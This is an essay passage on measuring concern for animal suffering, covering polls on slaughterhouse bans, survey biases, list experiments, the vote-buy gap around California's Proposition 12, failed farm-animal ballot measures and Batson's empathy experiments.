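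In a survey of 700 people, 20.4% supported the ban. Among those also asked to explain their answer, 7.9% supported it. The 95% confidence intervals (11.0% to 34.7% and 4.3% to 14.0%) overlap, so it is unclear how much difference asking for reasons made. In a second survey of 2,698 people, all of whom had to give reasons, 15.7% supported the ban and 67.7% opposed it. Rethink Priorities suspects the 15.7% figure is a little high because the survey also contained many questions about rat poison, which may have made people more sympathetic to animals.

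### Why support fell

At least three things could have inflated the original figure. One is *agreement bias*, a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. The 2017 survey was open to this bias because, for nearly every statement, agreeing meant siding with animals. (The statement about personal choice was an exception, and the same bias may have pushed agreement with it towards 97.5%.) Researchers usually check for the bias by reversing the statement. The institute's surveys have since included "I oppose a ban on slaughterhouses", which Our World in Data's *Bans on factory farming and slaughterhouses* (2026) lists beside the original. If 47% agree that they support a ban and 70% agree that they oppose it, at least 17% of people agree with both.

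It is uncertain, though, how much agreement bias matters here. Britton and Norwood (2022) tested for it in *Can Identity Theory Improve Survey Design?* by showing some people "I always vote" and others "Sometimes I fail to vote", along with similar pairs. They found no significant effect, but none of the reversed statements was about animals.

A second problem is *cheap talk*, which means answers that commit the speaker to nothing. The 2017 respondents also imagined receiving $10 and said they would give an average of $5.97 to an effective farm-animal charity. Because the money was hypothetical, that average is not a reliable estimate of what people would actually give. Rethink Priorities' wording made the proposal sound more real, but supporting it still committed respondents to nothing.

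The third is that people may not have considered what a ban would involve. Britton and Norwood surveyed 2,354 Americans in 2019 and gave about half of them longer versions of the statements, such as "I support a ban on slaughterhouses and will stop eating meat." Fewer people agreed with the longer versions. The added words state the consequence of a ban, but they also turn an opinion about policy into a personal promise. Someone who would vote for a ban but intends to eat meat until it passes would have to disagree.

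When Britton and Norwood varied the order of the questions, a typical change in the preceding questions moved answers by only about 0.06 on a seven-point scale. They had also expected the order to matter. The 2017 respondents had already agreed that they felt some discomfort about the food industry and that farmed animals feel pain much as humans do, and they may have wanted to stay consistent.

We can't tell how much each of these causes contributed to the fall from 43% to about 16%, because Rethink Priorities changed the wording, the answer options and the sample all at once. Its version isn't neutral either, since respondents who believe the opponents' assurance that current practices are humane have little reason to want a ban. The original result is easy to repeat. In *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey*, Ladak and Anthis (2021) surveyed 1,113 adults in 2020 and found attitudes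 broadly stable since 2017. The series had reached 7,165 participants by 2025, according to *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey 2017–2025* (Anthis and Ladak, 2026). But a biased question can produce the same bias each time it is asked, so consistent results don't show that the original figure is accurate.

More fundamentally, neither number measures the share of Americans who want less suffering, because a slaughterhouse ban is about killing. A person could oppose the ban while wanting every pig to live comfortably and die painlessly, or support it because they think killing is wrong, without giving much thought to pain.

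### Answers people give to look good

*Social desirability bias* is the tendency to give the answer one thinks others would approve of. Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Desirability Atlas*, distinguish three reasons for it. People may fear material consequences such as a fine, worry about what others will think of them, or want to go on thinking well of themselves. The bias can be large. In a study of Ugandan businesses that had evaded tax, 85% denied it. Researchers could check those answers against records, but no such records exist for how much a person cares about hens.

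The evidence on farm animals is indirect. Piper and Kühl (2020), in *Biased Survey Results as Basis of Political Decision-Making*, used questionnaires that measure how prone people are to give socially desirable answers. They attributed the gap between what citizens say about farm animals and what consumers buy to this bias.

The simplest remedy is anonymity, which helps when respondents worry about what an interviewer will think. It doesn't help when they don't want to admit even to themselves that they prefer, say, cheap bacon. For those cases, Bursztyn and colleagues suggest wording the question so that the unflattering answer is easier to give, or asking about other people.

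In *Direct Versus Indirect Questioning*, Lusk and Norwood (2009) asked Americans about other people's views as well as their own. Only 15.6% said that low meat prices mattered more to them than the well-being of farm animals, but 67.5% said this was true of the average American. Lusk and Norwood take this as a sign that people care much less about farm animals than they say, because they assume respondents project their own views onto others.

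That may be partly right, but the 67.5% does not estimate how many Americans put prices first. Suppose 51% of them did and everybody knew it. Everyone could then truthfully say that the average American puts prices first, and the indirect question would give 100%. People may also think worse of others than of themselves.

A *list experiment* hides each person's answer. Suppose researchers want to know how many people would pay two dollars more a dozen for eggs from uncaged hens. They split 1,000 people at random into two groups of 500. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle" and "I have been to Canada". The other group sees the same four plus "I would pay two dollars more for cage-free eggs". Everyone reports only *how many* of the statements are true of them.

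If the average is 1.90 in the group with four statements and 2.42 in the group with five, the extra statement must account for the difference:

2.42 − 1.90 = 0.52

So about 52% would pay, although nobody can tell which people they are. If a third group of 500 gets the question directly and 70% say yes, the difference of 18 percentage points is the estimate of social desirability bias.

This secrecy makes the estimate less precise. If the counts in each group have a standard deviation of about 1, the standard error of the difference is √(1/500 + 1/500), or about 0.063, and the 95% confidence interval for the 52% runs from about 40% to 64%. The direct question has a margin of error of only about 4 points either way, and the list experiment would need nearly 5,000 people in each group to match it. The estimated bias is also imprecise, and could be anywhere from 5 to 31 points.

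Lai, Boaitey and Minegishi (2022), in *Behind the veil*, ran a list experiment on ballot measures about farm animals and found that direct questions consistently overstated support. That fits the other evidence, though Bursztyn and colleagues warn that list experiments sometimes fail to improve accuracy, because counting confuses people or the odd format makes the topic seem more sensitive. List experiments also can't correct for people who are wrong about what they would do. Someone who sincerely believes that she would pay the two dollars will count the statement as true, and she may still buy the cheaper box.

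If people exaggerate their concern for animals to look good, they must at least believe that others admire such concern, but this doesn't show that they share it.

### Populations that nobody will ever see

Questions about imaginary worlds avoid some of these difficulties. In *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), Lucius Caviola, David Althaus, Andreas Mogensen and Geoffrey Goodwin report nine experiments with 5,776 participants on how people judge whole populations. Participants thought a population needed more happy people than unhappy ones to be good overall, so they gave suffering somewhat more weight than happiness. They also thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones.

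These judgements come closer to concern for suffering as such than the farm polls do. No participant will ever meet the people in an imaginary world. Looking away can't relieve anyone's distress about them, since they don't exist, and nobody earns thanks for helping them. The participants don't have to defend their diets, and it is not obvious which answer would make them look good. (Wild animals mostly suffer unobserved too, but they are real, and people have strong views about leaving nature alone.)

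One finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that people want there to be less suffering. Participants cared about average welfare as well as the total, which led them to prefer adding suffering people to an already miserable world if the new people were less miserable than the rest. If 1,000 people each have a welfare of −10 and another 1,000 arrive with −6 each, the average improves from −10 to −8. But the total worsens from −10,000 to −16,000, and twice as many people are suffering. Anyone who considers this an improvement is judging the world by its average welfare rather than by how much suffering it contains.

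Participants preferred a better total more strongly when the researchers prompted them to reflect. Perhaps people form a quick impression of the average, then notice the extra thousand on a second look. On Watson's account, the considered answer is the better guide to what they value.

Even so, people can consistently judge one imaginary world better than another without wanting it or being willing to give anything up for it. The participants also had to think about the suffering to answer, so their judgements show only what people think of unseen suffering when their attention is drawn to it.

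### Questions that separate ending suffering from hiding it

None of the farm polls offered a choice between ending suffering and moving it out of sight, though a ban can do either. Rethink Priorities recounts that in 2022, 48% of voters in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, backed a ban on new slaughterhouses inside the city. The campaign's organisers reportedly had no objection to slaughterhouses elsewhere.

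A survey could offer the choice directly. Calling a vet for the neighbour's dog also got rid of the unpleasant sight, so here the suffering that ends has to be suffering the respondent would never have seen. Suppose that a county has money for one pig project, that every option costs the respondent the same, and that sows now live in crates too narrow to turn round in. Four questions would do most of the work:

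1. **The wall.** The county can move 100 sows on a remote farm from crates to roomy pens, or it can build a wall round a farm on your road, where 100 sows will stay in crates. Which do you prefer?
2. **The false report.** The county can move 100 sows to pens while you go on believing that they are in crates, or it can leave them in crates while you believe that they are in pens. Which do you prefer?
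3. **The stranger.** You can move 50 sows to pens yourself, or a stranger can move 60. Nobody will know what you chose. Which do you prefer?
4. **The flood.** The county can treat 50 pigs that a worker has beaten, or 60 pigs with equally painful injuries from a flood. Which do you prefer?

Half the respondents should see each pair of options in the opposite order, and everyone should answer again two weeks later.

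| Answers | What they would suggest |
|---|---|
| Remote farm, sows in pens, stranger, flood | Concern for suffering as such, or a duty to reduce suffering wherever it occurs |
| Wall, and the comforting false report | Aversion to witnessing, including distress at what she knows |
| Wall, but sows in pens | Some concern for the sows, enough to put up with bad news but not with the sight |
| Remote farm, but the comforting false report | Distress at knowing about suffering, more than at seeing it |
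| Moves 50 sows herself | Warm glow, or a sense that the duty is hers |
| Treats the beaten pigs | Objection to cruelty |
| Different answers two weeks later | No settled preference |

If the survey asked only about the wall, a person who chose the remote farm just to stop thinking about the suffering would be mistaken for someone who cares about suffering itself.

Offering the false report pushes people towards the kinder answer, because choosing it means knowingly leaving 100 sows in crates. A respondent may feel guilty about that while she fills in the form, even if she would be content afterwards. The wish to look good pushes people the same way, because it is fairly clear which answers are flattering. A list experiment with the statement "I would choose the wall" would help with the wish to look good but not with the guilt.

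The survey should also vary the number of sows. If a man prefers the wall to helping 100 sows on the remote farm, the survey can raise the number to 200, then 1,000, then 10,000. He cares a good deal about animals he will never see if he switches at 200, and a little if he holds out until 10,000. The survey should report the share of people who switch at each number, not the average.

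## Comparing what people buy with how they vote

Answering a survey costs nothing, but shoppers pay for the eggs they choose, and voters have to live with the laws they help pass. In 2018, most of the eggs Californians bought came from caged hens, yet most of those who voted on Proposition 12, a ballot measure to ban such eggs from the state's shops, supported it. Economists call this difference the *vote-buy gap*, which they measure as the share of people who vote to ban a product minus the share who already avoid buying it.

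Hardly any of these voters would ever see the hens, whichever side won, so people who care only about suffering they can see had no reason to vote yes.

### What Californians voted for

The California Secretary of State's *Statement of Vote* (2018) lists 7,551,434 votes for Proposition 12 and 4,499,702 against, so 62.7% were in favour. But only about half of eligible Californians took part in the election, so the yes voters made up 30% of everyone eligible. Nobody knows how the people who didn't take part would have voted.

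Since 2015, California had required at least 116 square inches for each caged hen, somewhat more than a sheet of letter paper, compared with 67 to 86 in an ordinary battery cage (Vukina, Oh and Moschini, *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap*, 2025). Proposition 12 went further, requiring farmers to eliminate cages by the end of 2021 and keep hens in housing where they could roam, perch and bathe in dust. It covered eggs from other states too, so producers could not avoid the rules by moving their cages out of state. It also set minimum space for breeding pigs and veal calves, so a yes vote was not only about hens.

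Voters had good reason to expect higher prices, because the official guide sent to every registered voter carried the headline "Consumer Prices Likely to Increase" (Woolley, 2026, in *Essays on the Economics of Animal Welfare*). By contrast, the polls on banning slaughterhouses had mostly left respondents to work out the consequences themselves.

### How many Californians bought cage-free eggs

The share of eggs bought that were cage-free is harder to measure than the vote. Vukina and colleagues put cage-free eggs at 14% or 15% of the eggs sold in California in 2018. Woolley used checkout records from the same company for the same year and found 25%, or 30% with pasture-raised and other premium eggs, or 31.7% in the places he analysed.

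Vukina and colleagues and Woolley measured slightly different things. Vukina and colleagues calculated the cage-free share for each of 877 stores, then averaged the stores in each postal area. Woolley could identify the type of housing for only about half of the egg products in the data, and he left the rest out of his shares. If the rest were mostly plain caged eggs, whose sellers have the least reason to advertise how the hens live, his figures are too high. His 31.7% is higher still because he had to drop areas where stores sold too few cage-free eggs for him to estimate demand.

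The answer also depends on whether one counts spending or eggs. White eggs with no special claims fell from 41% of American spending on eggs in January 2008 to 27% in December 2018, according to the USDA Economic Research Service. This doesn't show an equally large move towards kinder eggs, because more expensive eggs make up a larger share of spending than of the eggs sold. The most popular claim, with nearly 20% of the market, was also about antibiotics rather than how hens live. Bovay and Sumner (2013) put specialty eggs at only 3.8% of the national market by number in 2010.

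We can't be sure whether most buyers of caged eggs voted to ban them, because the answer depends on which figure we use for the cage-free share of eggs, but we can safely say that millions did. Suppose that every buyer of cage-free eggs voted yes, and that the share of eggs is also the share of voters. If 15% of voters bought cage-free, the other 47.7 points of the yes vote came from the 85% who bought caged eggs, which means 56% of them voted for the ban. If 30% bought cage-free or better, 47% of the remaining voters did.

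### What the premium at the shop tells us

Cage-free eggs cost more, but estimates of the difference vary with the stores and kinds of egg compared. Vukina and colleagues found an average premium of $1.37 a dozen in California, and Woolley found $1.06 for large, non-organic eggs. Bovay and Sumner cite an older national estimate of $1, which added 56% to the price of white eggs.

A single purchase shows only whether a shopper thinks the better eggs are worth the premium. To estimate how much they are worth to shoppers, economists look at how purchases change with price. Allender and Richards (2010), in *Consumer Impact of Animal Welfare Regulation in the California Poultry Industry*, did this for individual households and estimated a willingness to pay of 54 cents a dozen. Woolley's median is 11 cents, and both figures are well below the premium.

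Even the 11 cents may not reflect concern for the hens. In *Do Consumers Really Know What Cage-Free Is and What It Entails?* (2023), Caputo, Staples and colleagues surveyed 961 American egg buyers, and 64% thought that kinder farming makes eggs healthier for people, although the nutritional values are nearly identical. Of thirteen features, price mattered most to respondents when they bought eggs, followed by taste and safety. Animal welfare came sixth, and more people named it among the least important features than among the most important.

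### Why the same person might do both

Vukina and colleagues show with a simple model that a person who buys caged eggs and votes to ban them may be acting consistently.

In the model everyone buys one dozen eggs. A caged dozen costs *p*₁ and a cage-free dozen costs *p*₂. Having eggs is worth *u* to our shopper, and she minds every caged dozen that anybody buys, including her own, by an amount λ (the Greek letter lambda), which we can state in dollars. *N*₁ other people buy caged eggs. Her well-being is then

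*u* − λ(*N*₁ + 1) − *p*₁ if she buys caged eggs

*u* − λ*N*₁ − *p*₂ if she buys cage-free eggs

The second is larger when λ > *p*₂ − *p*₁, so she buys cage-free only if avoiding one caged dozen is worth more to her than the premium. Other people's eggs don't affect the comparison, because those people will buy the same eggs whatever she does.

A ban changes everybody's eggs at once. Nobody buys caged eggs any more, so her well-being becomes *u* − *p*₂. If she was buying caged eggs before, this is an improvement when λ(*N*₁ + 1) > *p*₂ − *p*₁, which we can rearrange as

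λ > (*p*₂ − *p*₁) / (1 + *N*₁)

Suppose cage-free eggs cost a dollar more per dozen, 99 other people each buy a dozen caged eggs, and a shopper would pay up to 5 cents to prevent the sale of each caged dozen. Buying cage-free would cost her a dollar and prevent the sale of only one caged dozen, so she buys the caged eggs. A ban would also cost her a dollar, but it would prevent the sale of all 100 caged dozens, which is worth 5 dollars to her, so she votes for it. She would vote for it as long as preventing the sale of each dozen was worth more than one cent to her.

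This is the public-good problem that the first section described with the thousand people and the farm. A shopper who pays more for a product funds only her own share of the improvement. If a ballot measure passes, she pays the same amount, but everyone else pays too, so the whole improvement gets funded.

When a whole state votes, the threshold is close to zero. If ten million other people buy caged eggs, our shopper should support the ban if she would pay more than one hundred-thousandth of a cent to prevent each dozen. The model therefore implies that practically everyone who cares at all votes yes, and that the 37% who voted no didn't care at all, which is hard to believe. Vukina and colleagues used registration with right-leaning parties as a stand-in for not caring, and it was by far their strongest predictor. A one-standard-deviation increase in it went with a vote-buy gap about 11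 points smaller. But a Republican may care about hens and still dislike the government telling farmers how to build barns.

A yes vote alone is therefore also weak evidence of how strongly someone feels, because if the threshold for voting yes is that low, even a very slight preference is enough.

The model shows how a gap between voting and buying could arise, but the precinct data are only weak evidence that it explains the actual gap. Vukina and colleagues compared 18,837 voting precincts and found the gap slightly larger where the cage-free premium was higher, as the model predicts. Almost any theory would predict the same, because people buy fewer cage-free eggs where they cost more, and that alone widens the gap. A better test would be whether the gap grows with the number of people the vote will bind, as the model also predicts. Vukina and colleagues could not test this because all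 of California voted on a single law.

People's votes and purchases also differ on issues that don't involve animals. In 1976, 64% of Michigan's voters approved compulsory deposits on drinks containers, when returnable containers made up less than 15% of the beer containers people bought, according to Vukina and colleagues. Compassion presumably doesn't explain that gap. Because people will vote for many kinds of public improvement that they don't buy on their own, they may care about hens even if few of them buy cage-free eggs, though a gap between votes and egg sales doesn't prove that they do.

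### Putting a price on the vote

Woolley went further and tried to estimate how much the ban was worth to the people who voted on it. His method has two parts, one for purchases and one for votes.

He got the 11 cents from shop data. It covers everything a typical buyer gains from choosing a cage-free dozen herself, including taste, health and a clear conscience. The ban would make her pay about $1.06 more per dozen, leaving her about 95 cents worse off on each one. Californians eat about 25 dozen eggs a year each, and would eat about one dozen fewer at the higher price. The ban would therefore cost a typical buyer of caged eggs roughly $23 a year. She should vote for it only if it is worth more than that to her for reasons unrelated to her own eggs. Economists call this *non-use value*, meaning what a person would pay for a state of the world apart from anything she consumes.

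Because the premium varied, the ban would cost people more in some precincts than in others. Woolley compared votes in 19,061 precincts, allowing for party, income, education and several other differences. At first he found no relation between what the ban would cost and how people voted.

That may have been because places where people love expensive food tend to have both high premiums and a lot of sympathy for hens, and the sympathy hides the effect of the cost. To get around this, he used an *instrument*, something that shifts local prices without depending on local tastes. His instrument was how heavily the supermarket chains in an area stocked cage-free eggs in their other stores. A chain whose policy is to stock them widely will affect prices in a town whether or not many people there care about hens.

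With the instrument, each extra dollar a year in cost lowered caged-egg buyers' support for the ban by 1.5 to 2 percentage points where those buyers were evenly split. Woolley used this to calculate the annual cost at which a precinct's caged-egg buyers would split evenly, which is what the ban is worth to the median buyer. He estimates it at about $20 a year, of which about $2.60 is for her own eggs (11 cents times 24 dozen) and about $17 is non-use value.

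The ban is worth $17 to the middle buyer of caged eggs but would cost her $23, so she narrowly votes no. This fits Woolley's estimate that about 47% of such buyers voted yes. The ban passed because people who already bought better eggs, and people who ate none, had little or nothing to lose.

Woolley supports the model by noting that it predicts 64% of Californians gain from the ban, close to the 63% who voted for it. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because he fitted the model to the votes of nearly all the state's precincts, so its total should be close to the actual one. The instrument is also open to question, since chains that stock a lot of cage-free eggs may open stores where the people who want them live. Voters were also deciding about pigs and calves, so some of the 17 dollars may be for those animals, while the 23 dollars leaves out any rise in the price of pork.

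A later survey measured the same value in reverse. Faunalytics' *Are Consumers Willing To Give Up Animal Welfare Regulations?* asked 3,000 people in California, Massachusetts and Nevada, which all require cage-free eggs, how much cheaper eggs would have to become before they would vote to bring cages back. The Californian average was $1.71 a dozen, or about $41 a year at 24 dozen. Three of the researchers, Penn, Hu and Lai, point out that farmers could not cut their prices by that much even with cages. Nearly a third of respondents across the three states said that no saving would be enough.

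These people were only answering questions, though, and their answers suggest that many had no fixed sum in mind. When Californians were asked to imagine paying $8.11 a dozen instead of their usual $4.58, the saving they demanded doubled to $3.41, even though cages are no worse for hens when eggs cost more. Respondents seem to have thought of a fair discount, around 40%, rather than what a hen's comfort was worth to them. We should expect this if the no-settled-preference explanation is right.

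### Voting on cookies

California's figures for voting and egg purchases come from different groups of people. Some voters don't buy eggs, and many egg buyers don't vote, so the people who voted to ban caged eggs could in principle not be the people who bought them. Paul, Lusk and colleagues (2019) ruled this out in *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs* by observing the same people both voting and buying.

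Participants could use real money to buy a cookie made with cage-free eggs, a cheaper cookie made with eggs from caged hens, or a snack with no animal products, or they could buy nothing. Each group of participants then voted on whether to ban the cheaper cookie for all its members. If the ban passed, they had to choose again from what was left. In the control condition, about 80% of those who had chosen the caged-egg cookie voted to ban it.

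One explanation for the gap is that shoppers don't realise what they or others are buying. When the researchers told participants clearly which eggs were in each cookie, the gap shrank but didn't close. According to *Why don't we vote like we shop?*, an account of the experiment by its co-author Lusk, the share voting for the ban was still 15 to 20 points above the share of snacks bought with cage-free eggs. The published paper reports qualified support for the explanation that shoppers hold mistaken beliefs. The thesis that first reported the experiment, *Experiment on the Divergence in Consumer and Voting Behavior*, found no strong support for any explanation.

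Mistakes of this kind are easy to make in a real shop. When Caputo and colleagues asked for the first word that came to mind, people answered "cruel", "inhumane" and "sad" for "caged eggs" but "normal" and "regular" for "conventional eggs", though both terms describe the same eggs. A carton seldom has the word "caged" on it, whereas the title of Proposition 12 mentioned the confinement of farm animals. The ballot therefore reminded people of the hens at the moment of choosing, which the shop doesn't do. On that view, the yes vote reflects what people want when they are thinking about the hens, which they seldom do while shopping, and some may prefer not to.

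The experiment also tested the public-good explanation more directly than was possible in California, because some groups had about five members and others about fifty. Under the model, if the premium is 50 cents and everyone else chooses the caged-egg cookie, a person in a group of five should back the ban if avoiding each caged-egg cookie is worth more than 10 cents to her. In a group of fifty, the threshold is one cent. More people should meet the lower threshold, so the gap should be larger in the large groups, but it was larger in the small ones.

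That is a problem for the model, though perhaps not a fatal one. Fifty cookies contain very few eggs, so a participant might reasonably have thought that the difference between five cookies and fifty wouldn't affect any hens. But if she still voted to ban the cookie, she can't have based her vote on a careful estimate of how many hens the ban would help. Lusk is left with the possibility that people simply have different preferences when they vote and when they shop, and admits that this is not very satisfying.

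The ban had a drawback that participants may not have foreseen. Once only the more expensive cookies remained, between 22% and 43% of those who had bought a cookie bought nothing, depending on the condition.

### What a yes vote might express

Proposition 12 passed by just over three million votes, so no single vote changed the result. Most voters must have known that theirs was very unlikely to, so they could vote for kinder treatment of farm animals without expecting their own vote to raise the price of their food.

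The idea of *expressive voting* is that people vote partly for the pleasure of supporting a cause. Suppose a voter thinks there is one chance in a million that her vote will decide the result, and that the ban would cost her 23 dollars a year. Voting yes adds about two-thousandths of a cent to her expected annual egg bill, so even a little pleasure from siding with the hens outweighs the expected cost. In the shop, the same pleasure would cost her an extra dollar a dozen. On this account, we should expect a vote-buy gap if people like to feel kind but are sensitive to the price, which is close to the warm-glow explanation.

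Woolley accepts that his method cannot exclude this. To treat the 17 dollars as the value of better lives for hens, he has to assume that people get nothing from the act of voting yes. If they do get something from it, he says, the 17 dollars is an upper limit. He compares the problem to Kahneman and Knetsch's "purchase of moral satisfaction", except that here people would get the satisfaction by voting.

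There are some reasons to doubt that the votes were purely expressive. If Woolley's instrument works, support fell where the ban would cost people more, and someone who votes only to feel kind has no reason to consider the price of eggs. In the cookie experiment, a vote in a group of five had a fair chance of deciding what the voter could eat a few minutes later. People voting for show should have been more careful in the small groups, but they weren't.

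Someone who cares about hens also has a reason to vote, even with a small chance of deciding the result. Woolley puts caged eggs at about 70% of the market, and Californians eat some 12 billion eggs a year. If a hen lays 300 a year, about 28 million caged hens supply them. A one-in-a-million chance of helping all those hens is worth the same, on average, as helping 28 for certain. That is a large benefit for an expected cost to the voter of two-thousandths of a cent. The odds reduce the expected cost and the expected benefit by the same proportion, so voting remains worthwhile for anyone whose concern grows with the number of hens.

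A sincere expression of values would still matter. A vote may be closer to what a person values, in Watson's sense, than a purchase she makes while distracted by a child, but it might also be closer to how she would like to see herself.

Ballots don't record voters' reasons, so other explanations could also fit the vote. Some voters may want the law to deal with cages so that they can stop thinking about them after the campaign's reminders. Others may consider caging hens cruel but feel nothing about hens that die of disease in a well-run barn.

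### Seventeen dollars and 700 million dozen eggs

We can make a rough estimate from Woolley's figures. Twelve billion eggs are a billion dozen, so if 70% came from caged hens, the ban would change about 700 million dozen a year. Our typical buyer values that change at 17 dollars, which, divided evenly, is about 2.4 millionths of a cent per dozen.

For a single dozen of her own, she would pay 11 cents. That is about four and a half million times as much.

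A caged hen suffers just as much whether her eggs go to the shopper or to a stranger. If the shopper wanted less suffering for its own sake, and her concern grew in proportion to the number of hens, she would value a stranger's dozen as much as her own, apart from any benefit she got from eating her own. So either her concern grows far more slowly than the number of hens, or very little of the 11 cents reflects concern for hens.

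The second possibility would be consistent with proportional concern, but only if that concern is extremely weak. Suppose she pays the 11 cents purely because she thinks cage-free eggs taste better or are better for her, as many people do. Then the two figures don't conflict, and she may well care about every caged hen equally, at 2.4 millionths of a cent a dozen. At that rate, a year outside a cage for 28 million hens is worth less to her than a takeaway dinner.

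Or she may feel that buying caged eggs makes her partly to blame for the cages. If so, she'll pay something to avoid that blame and much less to spare anyone else from it, which would explain why her own dozen matters so much more to her.

A limited budget explains part of the difference. At 11 cents for each of 700 million dozen, the ban would be worth 77 million dollars a year to her, which is more than she could pay. The model of Vukina and colleagues implies an even larger sum. It assumes that a person minds every caged dozen equally, so anyone who pays a premium of one dollar a dozen for her own eggs should be willing to pay 700 million dollars a year for the ban. Nobody is, so the value of each further dozen must fall at some point. But most people could find 100 or 500 dollars a year for something that mattered a great deal to them, so a lack of money can't explain why the figure stops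 at 17 dollars.

Concern as small as 2.4 millionths of a cent can still add up to a good deal across many hens and many people, if there is some way to collect it. California had about 25 million eligible voters. If each valued the ban at 17 dollars, together they would value it at about 430 million dollars a year, or 61 cents for every dozen eggs from caged hens. That is more than five times what the typical shopper would pay at the till.

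The comparison is also limited because everyone voted on the same hens. *Scope insensitivity* means valuing the relief of many sufferers little more than the relief of a few, and researchers can show it directly only by changing the number of sufferers. We can't tell from one referendum whether our typical voter would have paid 17 dollars or only 8.50 to free half as many hens.

### Ballots that failed

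A measure similar to Proposition 12 also passed in Massachusetts in 2016, with 77% of the vote, according to Woolley. But voters have rejected other measures for farm animals by large margins.

In September 2022, about 63% of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to end factory farming. It would have required farms to meet roughly the standards of the country's main organic label after a long transition, and applied to imported food as well. In November 2024, about 64% of voters in Denver, Colorado, rejected a ban on slaughterhouses in the city, which had one large lamb plant. On the same day, about 85% of voters in Sonoma County, California, rejected Measure J, which would have phased out large animal farms there.

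Sonoma is the most instructive of these because it had also voted on Proposition 12. The official count there in 2018 was 124,640 for and 77,592 against, or 61.6% in favour. Six years later, only about 15% supported Measure J. The county's electorate had changed a little, but hardly enough to explain the difference.

One difference between these measures is who would bear the losses. Proposition 12 spread its cost over everyone's shopping, at perhaps 20-odd dollars a year, and the farmers who had to rebuild their barns were mostly strangers to the people voting. Measure J would have closed farms that Sonoma's voters drive past, run by families some of them knew. The Denver measure similarly threatened workers at a local plant. If people respond most to harm they can picture, it is unsurprising that these two measures failed, because the human losses were visible and the animals' suffering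 was hidden. Even so, a voter could reasonably think that a neighbour's livelihood matters more than a change in how some cows live.

Someone who cared about suffering wherever it happened might also have voted no, because neither local measure stopped anyone from buying meat or milk from elsewhere. If the lambs would only have gone to a slaughterhouse in another town, perhaps after a longer journey, closing the Denver plant would not have spared them, just as King Xuan's order did not spare the sheep. A person who wanted slaughter out of her own city might still have voted for the closure.

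That excuse doesn't apply to Switzerland, since the proposal covered imports. But the proposal was far more ambitious than Proposition 12 and would have raised the price of most animal products, not just eggs, veal and pork. Switzerland had also already banned battery cages and capped the size of herds, so some voters may have cared about farm animals but thought the law had dealt with the worst treatment. Others may have been willing to pay 17 dollars a year but not several hundred.

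The ballot measures that passed or failed are not a fair sample of what people would support, because campaigners choose which measures to put on a ballot, and those who want to win choose cheap and popular ones. Vukina and colleagues count 19 state laws on farm animal welfare in eleven states. Voters passed only six of these laws directly, and nearly all 19 concern the confinement of hens, sows or calves. Americans eat billions of chickens raised for meat, many of which grow so fast that they can barely walk, but no state has asked its voters what they would pay to prevent this.

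## Giving people an easy way to stop watching

In an election, everyone votes on the same question under the same conditions, so the results can't show whether a voter wants hens to suffer less or wants to stop hearing about them. In a laboratory, researchers can keep the suffering and what helping requires the same, and change only how easily people can stop watching.

Daniel Batson and his colleagues built a long series of experiments on this idea. They made it easy for some people to stop watching someone suffer and made others keep watching, like giving some of the dog's neighbours a curtain and making others stand at the window. A person who wants only to relieve her own distress should help less often when leaving is easy, but this should make no difference if she wants the pain to stop for the sufferer's sake.

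### Taking Elaine's place

Batson, Duncan and colleagues reported the best-known of these experiments in *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* (1981). Each participant, a female student, believed she was watching another student, Elaine, over closed-circuit television. Elaine appeared to receive electric shocks at random intervals while performing a task, and the participant had to form an impression of how she coped. The shocks were fake, Elaine was working with the researchers, and the participant was watching a videotape.

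On the tape Elaine clearly found the shocks very uncomfortable. After the second trial she told Martha, the assistant, that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to them. Martha wondered whether the observer might be willing to take Elaine's place, and the experimenter then asked the participant whether they would.

The researchers varied how easily participants could stop watching and how much empathy they were likely to feel for Elaine. They told some participants that if they refused they would have to watch eight more trials, and told others that they could go. They also gave each participant a questionnaire about values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled in. They had the participant's own answers from a screening session several weeks earlier, so they could make Elaine's very similar or very different. Earlier work had suggested that people feel more empathy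 for those who resemble them.

*The Development of Altruism with Special Reference to Human Relationships* gives the shares who agreed to take the shocks:

| | Free to leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine unlike the participant | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine like the participant | 91% | 82% |

When Elaine was unlike the participants, most of them helped if they would otherwise have had to watch, but few helped if they could leave, as people would if they mainly wanted relief from watching. When Elaine was like them, nearly all of them helped whether or not they could leave. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, describe this as a one-versus-three pattern, with little helping in one condition and a lot in the other three. If everyone had wanted relief, helping should have dropped in both groups when participants could leave.

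But the experiment had only 44 participants, eleven in each cell, so the 18% is two women and the 91% is ten. The result that matters most for Batson is that an easy exit didn't reduce helping in the bottom row, where the two cells differ by one person. A 95% confidence interval for the effect of the exit on helping among those women runs from a fall of roughly 20 percentage points to a rise of roughly 40. On this evidence alone, an easy exit might have stopped quite a few of the sympathetic women from helping.

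Batson and Shaw count more than half a dozen experiments with this design, and say that the chance to leave consistently reduced helping only among people who felt more anxious and upset than sympathetic. In one experiment that didn't use shocks, by Miho Toi and Batson (1982), the person in need was Carol, a student who had broken her legs in a car accident and fallen behind in a course. Escape was hard for participants who expected to see her in class and easy for those who thought she would be studying at home.

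So some people still want to help when they no longer have to watch, but they may not want less suffering in general. All the participants saw Elaine react in the same way to the same shocks, so anyone who wanted less suffering for its own sake had as much reason to help her when she shared none of their interests. Yet among participants who were free to leave, 91% helped when her interests were similar to theirs and 18% helped when they weren't. The sympathetic participants seem to have cared about Elaine in particular, and they might have cared much less about another student in her place.

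### When the shocks hurt

Taking Elaine's place meant accepting some discomfort. Batson, O'Quin and colleagues (1983) made the prospect worse by telling participants that their shocks would be at the highest of four levels, "clearly painful but not harmful". This time even people who reported a good deal of empathy helped mainly when they could not leave.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards this result as compatible with Batson's view, because a person can sincerely want someone else's pain to stop and want even more to avoid her own. That's fair, but Batson's view then fits either result, so this one doesn't support it.

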